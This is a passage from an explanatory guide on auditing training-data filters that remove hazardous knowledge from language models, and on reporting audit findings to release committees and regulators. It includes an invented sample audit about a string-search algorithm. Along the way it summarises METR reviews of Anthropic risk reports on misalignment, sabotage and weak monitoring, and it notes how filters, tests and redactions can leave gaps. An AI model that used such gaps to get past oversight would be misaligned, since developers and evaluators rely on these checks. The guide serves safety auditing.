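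A filter can fail even when fixing it would not be enough. Suppose a filter missed a page containing the string-search algorithm, and the model now gives the algorithm in 80% of attempts. Tests on comparable new questions suggest it would derive the algorithm in 60% of attempts without the page. The developer should fix the filter before training the next model, but retraining this model would lower the rate only to 60%, so it would need other safeguards anyway.

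If only the developer runs the model, those safeguards can include screening classifiers and access limits. Developers of open-weight models have fewer options, and nobody can withdraw copies that are already public. Casper and colleagues discuss training methods that make a model harder to tamper with, and staged release, in which the developer gives partial access first and watches for problems before publishing the parameters. Enough fine-tuning can still undo tamper-resistant training, so if an answer is dangerous enough, the remaining remedy is to withhold the parameters.

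The weakest part of the rule is the phrase "acceptable cost". A developer who doesn't want to retrain can always say that a wider target would have removed too much science. The developer should have to support that claim with measurements, for instance by training small models with the wider filter and reporting what they lose. The developer also shouldn't be the only one to decide how much loss is acceptable, and that decision should preferably be made before the audit.

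A target that proves too narrow needs the same remedy whether or not its writer made a mistake. It may have been wide enough for a model that could make one inference but too narrow for a successor that can make more.

### Hard cases

Permitted textbook science is the most common hard case. Suppose the target expressly permits the mathematics of borders, and the model infers from it how far to slide the pattern. If the training text covered only what borders are and how to list them, the third finding applies, because removing that mathematics would sacrifice too much. If the text also included the hint that borders are useful in searching, the target may have been too narrow, since the developer could have removed that hint with little loss. If the text explained that the longest border determines the slide, it contained the central step of the algorithm, and the filter missed target material.

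Searching the training text for these sentences is worthwhile even if the auditor cannot tell which of them the model used. The most specific sentence is the best place to start because it is the easiest to remove.

A sibling case left in the training data, such as the Aho-Corasick method, is more likely to show that the target was too narrow. A filter could easily find this method because it is a single method with a well-known name, but removing it would make the model less useful to programmers. The developer could train two small models, one with the method in its data and one without. If the second model succeeds at string search far less often, the target should have covered the method. If the two do about equally well, removing the method would have little benefit.

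Small models may be unable to derive the algorithm any other way, so this comparison can overstate how much the removal would help with a large model. A redrawn target may also miss another sibling method. If a developer removes the Aho-Corasick method and the next model starts from yet another search method, the developer should consider whether the third finding now applies.

When a search tool supplies the premises, the auditor first has to repeat the test with the tool off. If the model then fails, the answer it gave with the tool on is not evidence against the filter. But the third finding still applies to the system users will get, because that system gives the answer. The developer could screen what the tool returns, limit the tool, or train the model not to combine the results. None of these would work reliably for an open-weight model, because users can connect it to their own search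 tool.

The tool may also hide a fault in the filter. A model that finds the answer by searching might have recalled it anyway from a page the filter missed, and only the test without the tool would show this.

If nobody wrote down the filter's target, the first two findings are hard to reach, because it is unclear which material the target includes. An auditor who defines the target after seeing the model's answer can make the filter look good or bad at will. The only clear exception is material that counts as missed under any description of the target because the developer's own method should have caught it. An example is a page full of terms from the developer's keyword list that stayed in the data because of a software error.

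In all other cases, the auditor should record the lack of a target as a separate fault. The developer should then write a target, with examples of what is permitted, and someone who hasn't seen the model's answers should check it. The auditor can use the new target to decide what to remove before the next training run, but can't fairly use it to say that the old filter missed something. If the current model gives the hazardous answer too easily, it needs other safeguards or a restricted release, regardless of what the developer meant to remove.

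## How to report the finding to those who decide

Someone other than the auditor usually decides whether to retrain, release or restrict the model. That person may have ten minutes for the report and no background in machine learning. The report's contents should depend on what that person can do.

### Who decides

A developer's release committee has the most choices. It can order a new filter and a new training run, add safeguards, limit access, or withhold the parameters. For example, before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the test results. The group concluded that the larger model did not reach OpenAI's High capability level in biology or cybersecurity, even after fine-tuning meant to bring out dangerous abilities. A release committee needs to know the remedy and what it would cost, because deleting a page that the filter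 missed takes different work from redefining what the filter should remove.

A regulator has fewer options but more power to enforce them. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model itself. It can also require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A report on an open-weight model is most useful to a regulator before release, since nobody can recall downloaded copies. Regulators also need the written filter target and its date to check whether the developer did what it promised.

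Government evaluators, such as AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States, mostly test models and advise. They need enough detail about an auditor's method to repeat the test, and their own reports show how to be open about a weak measurement. TechInformed, a technology news site, reported that government agencies testing Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, gave its overall ability a wider margin of error than other models'. The agencies explained that the model's hosting setup had limited them to a selection of tests, and that the overall estimate relied on only one of those. A reader who knows this can ask for more tests instead of arguing about the score.

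### What published filter results leave out

Moonshot released K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026 and announced that it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model solved 81%, and K3 solved 33.3%.

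Publishing a comparison with an uncut version is good practice, and few developers do it. But the same three scores can be summarized in very different ways. The cuts reduced the number of solved tasks by about 10%, doubled the share of unsolved tasks from 9.5% to 19%, and removed about a sixth of the improvement over K3. If attempts were independent and equally expensive, a user would need about 12% more of them and pay about 12% more. Anthropic's 33% reduction also depended on the choice of baseline. A report should give the raw scores next to any percentage calculated from them.

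The scores also don't show how the released model solved 81% of the tasks. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company cut material from the text for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and from the tasks for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3. The cuts are therefore not a pretraining data filter, and they would not remove anything K3 had already learned from its pretraining text. The model may have solved a task by recalling what K3 had learned, by applying the general coding skill that Moonshot deliberately kept, or by working out something new, and all three would raise the score equally.

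Outsiders can't easily check Moonshot's account, because they can download the released model but not the uncut version that Moonshot compared it with. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, praises the account's frankness but notes that it is part of a launch post, not a technical report.

Moonshot's figures are more informative about its stated aim. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company wants to avoid releasing open weights that push the frontier of hacking ability. According to Moonshot, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7%, so the cuts moved K3.1 Pro from above that rival to below it. A release committee could use this comparison. However, a standard based on comparison with rivals loosens whenever one of them publishes a stronger model.

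OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, by contrast, covers the remaining risk in much more detail than the filter. It describes the filter in about a sentence. OpenAI reused the filters it had built for GPT-4o, an earlier model, to remove harmful content from the pretraining text, especially hazardous biology knowledge. The card gives no detailed filter target and no scores for a matched model. To assess the remaining risk, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible at harmful tasks, then compared it with other models. In biology, at least one existing open model came close to it on most tests.

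That was a reasonable basis for deciding on release, but it isn't evidence about the filter, because the card's scores could have been the same if the filter had done nothing. OpenAI also let the fine-tuned model browse the web for the biology work, so it could have recalled, derived or looked up its correct answers.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research written for governments by more than 100 experts, is even less specific and treats training-data filtering as one of several technical safeguards. That helps an official deciding whether to fund research on filters. A developer that cites it in a release report has shown that filters can work, but hasn't shown that its own filter did.

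### Giving the reason for a verdict

A better example for an auditor comes from METR, which independently evaluates AI models and developers' claims about them. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's case that there was little risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and not because the safeguards or alignment training were strong. They also thought the report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

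Readers who know the reason for a verdict can judge how long it will last. If risk is low because the model isn't capable enough to do much harm, the verdict may not hold for the next model, whereas a verdict based on a safeguard holds for as long as the safeguard works.

Suppose a filtered model never writes the string-search algorithm. If it lacks the premises, the filter caused the failure, and the answer should stay hard to get until someone supplies them. If it has the premises but can't connect them, the next model may succeed. If the matched model also fails, we learn nothing about the filter from the test. A score of 0% is consistent with all three cases, and a committee would be wrong to treat them alike.

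In its reviews, METR also judges a conclusion separately from the evidence offered for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the claim, mostly because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests, but considered the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". An auditor may have to report that a filter probably worked, but that the developer's tests don't establish it.

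In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also gave a two-part verdict. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Similarly, a filtered model can fail to meet a limit that the developer set in advance but still be safe to release because of other safeguards.

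### What the standards ask for

Several standards cover what evaluators should report, though none is specific to filters. The closest in subject is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposal by McCaslin and colleagues for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. Its 28 criteria, in six categories, cover matters such as how developers built the test, how hard they tried to bring out the model's ability, what people score on the same test, and how the developers interpret the results. Developers can use it as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to judge a published report. It also includes examples of excellent reporting, which are probably more useful to a new auditor than the criteria alone.

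The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models in January 2026. It covers choosing a benchmark that suits the purpose, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. An automated benchmark normally gives a recalled answer and a derived one the same mark, so a developer could follow this sound general advice carefully and still not know which it had measured.

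The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice mentions filtering training data as one possible safeguard. Developers who sign the code send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that could pose a systemic risk. In it, they must explain why they consider the risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The second requirement matters most for an audit of a filter, because better reasoning is one such condition. The code also calls for random samples of what models wrote during tests, which might show a reader how a model reached some of its answers.

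The oldest of these standards has nothing to do with AI. Intelligence Community Directive 203 governs how US intelligence analysts write. It ties words for likelihood to ranges of probability:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

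Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

The auditor in the earlier example, who put the probability of a leak at 77%, should follow this rule. The first sentence should say that a leak is likely, and the second that confidence in this judgement is low because it depends on a guess about how well the model can reason without writing anything down. A committee that reads only "77%" might order a retraining run when a cheap test on new questions could settle most of the doubt.

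None of the four documents appears to ask evaluators to say whether a model recalled an answer or derived it, so an auditor of a filter has to add that.

### A sample report

In this sample, a developer called Larch tried to filter the Knuth-Morris-Pratt algorithm out of a model. The company, audit and figures are invented.

*Audit of the string-search filter, for Larch's release committee, 1 December 2026*

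Larch should not publish the model's parameters. It can offer the model on its own servers if it screens the answers for this algorithm. It should correct the filter and the filter target before the next training run.

Larch wrote the target in March 2026, before training. The filter was to remove every description, implementation and proof of the algorithm, under any name, but keep the mathematics of borders and all other search methods. Larch also decided then that each removed answer should take at least ten times as much effort to get from this model as from the matched model, and that it would accept a loss of up to 2% on programming tests.

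The auditor turned search tools off and asked the model 200 times for each of five answers that the filter had removed from the training data. The model gave each answer at least some of the time.

| Removed answer | Where it falls on the range | Likelihood | Confidence and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working program | Verbatim recall | Almost certain | High. A page in the training text has the same program, with the same misspelt comment. |
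| The limit of 2*n* steps | Recall in paraphrase | Likely | Moderate. The same page states the limit, but a model could work it out. |
| How far the pattern slides | Recalled premises | Likely | Moderate. A search found only permitted text about borders, but it finds only 60% of test paraphrases. |
| How to build the table of slides | Analogy from the Aho-Corasick method | Roughly even chance | Low. The model often mentions that method, but may not have relied on it. |
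| Why the method never misses a match | Derivation from general principles | Very likely | Moderate. The model needs long reasoning, and hints that don't imply the answer don't help. |

The next table compares the expected cost of a correct, checked answer.

| Removed answer | This model | Matched model | Cost ratio | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A working program | $1.10 | $1.00 | 1.1 | The filter missed target material |
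| The limit of 2*n* steps | $0.60 | $0.50 | 1.2 | The filter missed target material |
| How far the pattern slides | $0.90 | $0.30 | 3 | The filter did all it could, and that is not enough |
| How to build the table of slides | $6 | $1 | 6 | The target was too narrow |
| Why the method never misses a match | $40 | $2 | 20 | No fault, since the ratio is above the limit of 10 |

Deleting the leaked page would not be enough. A user could still get the slide for $0.90 and the table for $6, then have the model write and test the program for about $1.10. The total of $8 is eight times the cost of getting a program from the matched model, but still below the limit.

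The auditor therefore trained two small models, one with the Aho-Corasick method in its data and one without. Removing the method doubled the cost of working out the table and lowered programming scores by 1%. If the full-sized model behaves the same way, the program will cost about $14. Confidence in that estimate is low because small models have fewer other ways to find the answer. Larch should make both corrections in one training run.

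No acceptable filter would make the length of the slide hard to infer, so Larch will have to keep screening for it. Larch can't do that with an open-weight model, so before it publishes the next model's parameters, the committee will have to decide whether it can accept a cost ratio of 3 for that answer. The auditor did not test how much of the removed knowledge fine-tuning would restore, and would have to do so before any such release.

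Larch should repeat the audit when it changes the filter, trains the model further, connects the model to a search tool, or replaces the model with one that does better on the auditor's new problems of similar difficulty. It should repeat the audit by 1 June 2027 in any case, because better prompts and tools may make derivation cheaper. If the cost of deriving the proof halves, the proof's ratio will fall from 20 to 10, which is the limit.

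### Pass, fail and the grades between

The sample report puts its recommendation first because the committee has to say yes or no. The committee also needs to know what to do about a failure, and a verdict alone doesn't include that. If the auditor had written only "failed", Larch would probably have deleted the leaked page, paid for a new training run and failed again with a ratio of 8.

A developer can use finer grades to excuse a bad result. Larch's five cost ratios average about 6, so Larch could announce that its filter had raised the cost of the knowledge sixfold, even though the program, which most people would want, cost only 10% more. It could also describe a ratio of 6 as largely effective. Both descriptions are much harder to defend if the developer set its limit before the audit and the report compares each answer with that limit.

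The placements can be abused in the same way. If Larch could get the auditor to call the program a derivation instead of recall, the filter would appear to have missed nothing. Whoever places the answers on the range should therefore have no stake in the release, and should say what would follow if a placement were wrong. The placement of the table of slides is the weakest in the sample. If the model built the table from the mathematics of borders, removing the Aho-Corasick method may do little, and the filter may already have done all it could. Larch might then prefer to confirm the result with a larger pair of models before it redraws the target.

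A short report can omit distinctions that wouldn't change what the developer does. Verbatim recall and recall in paraphrase point to the same fault and the same remedy, so an auditor who can't tell them apart can report them together. But if the auditor can't tell recalled premises from a leaked paraphrase, the report should include both possibilities, because each would require a different response.

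### Public and restricted versions

Larch could publish its whole report because string search is harmless. If the subject were hazardous, the public version would have to leave out the answers, the exact questions, the location of any leaked page, and the reasoning that led to any derived answer. It would also have to leave out the list of premises, because the premises a developer must remove to block an answer are the ones someone needs to work it out.

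The public version of the report can still describe the target in general terms and include the number of answers at each point on the range, the findings, the remedies and what would call for a new test. It can also give the lowest cost ratio without naming the answer it belongs to. That figure matters more to the public than the average, and readers can't tell from it alone where to look.

The missing part may be what would change a reader's mind. In October, examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Developers usually control what the public sees, and they have commercial as well as safety reasons to remove things.

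Outside reviewers can partly make up for this. For its November review, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything, and whether any of its findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) drew on an unredacted copy and discussed the redactions in the public one. An auditor of a filter could ask for the same terms. The public version would then include a statement from someone who had read both versions on whether the missing material would change any of the findings.

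Many developers already have suitable readers. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares three model reports with the STREAM standard, mentions that several developers share many details of their tests with outside bodies such as national AI safety institutes. Someone outside the company may therefore have checked a detail that the public report omits. But readers can't assume this, so the report should name the body and list what it saw.

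That list matters because some outside reviewers see much more than others. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, whereas METR had extensive other non-public data for its November review. Someone who reads only the full audit of a filter can check whether the public version summarises it fairly, but not whether the audit itself is right.
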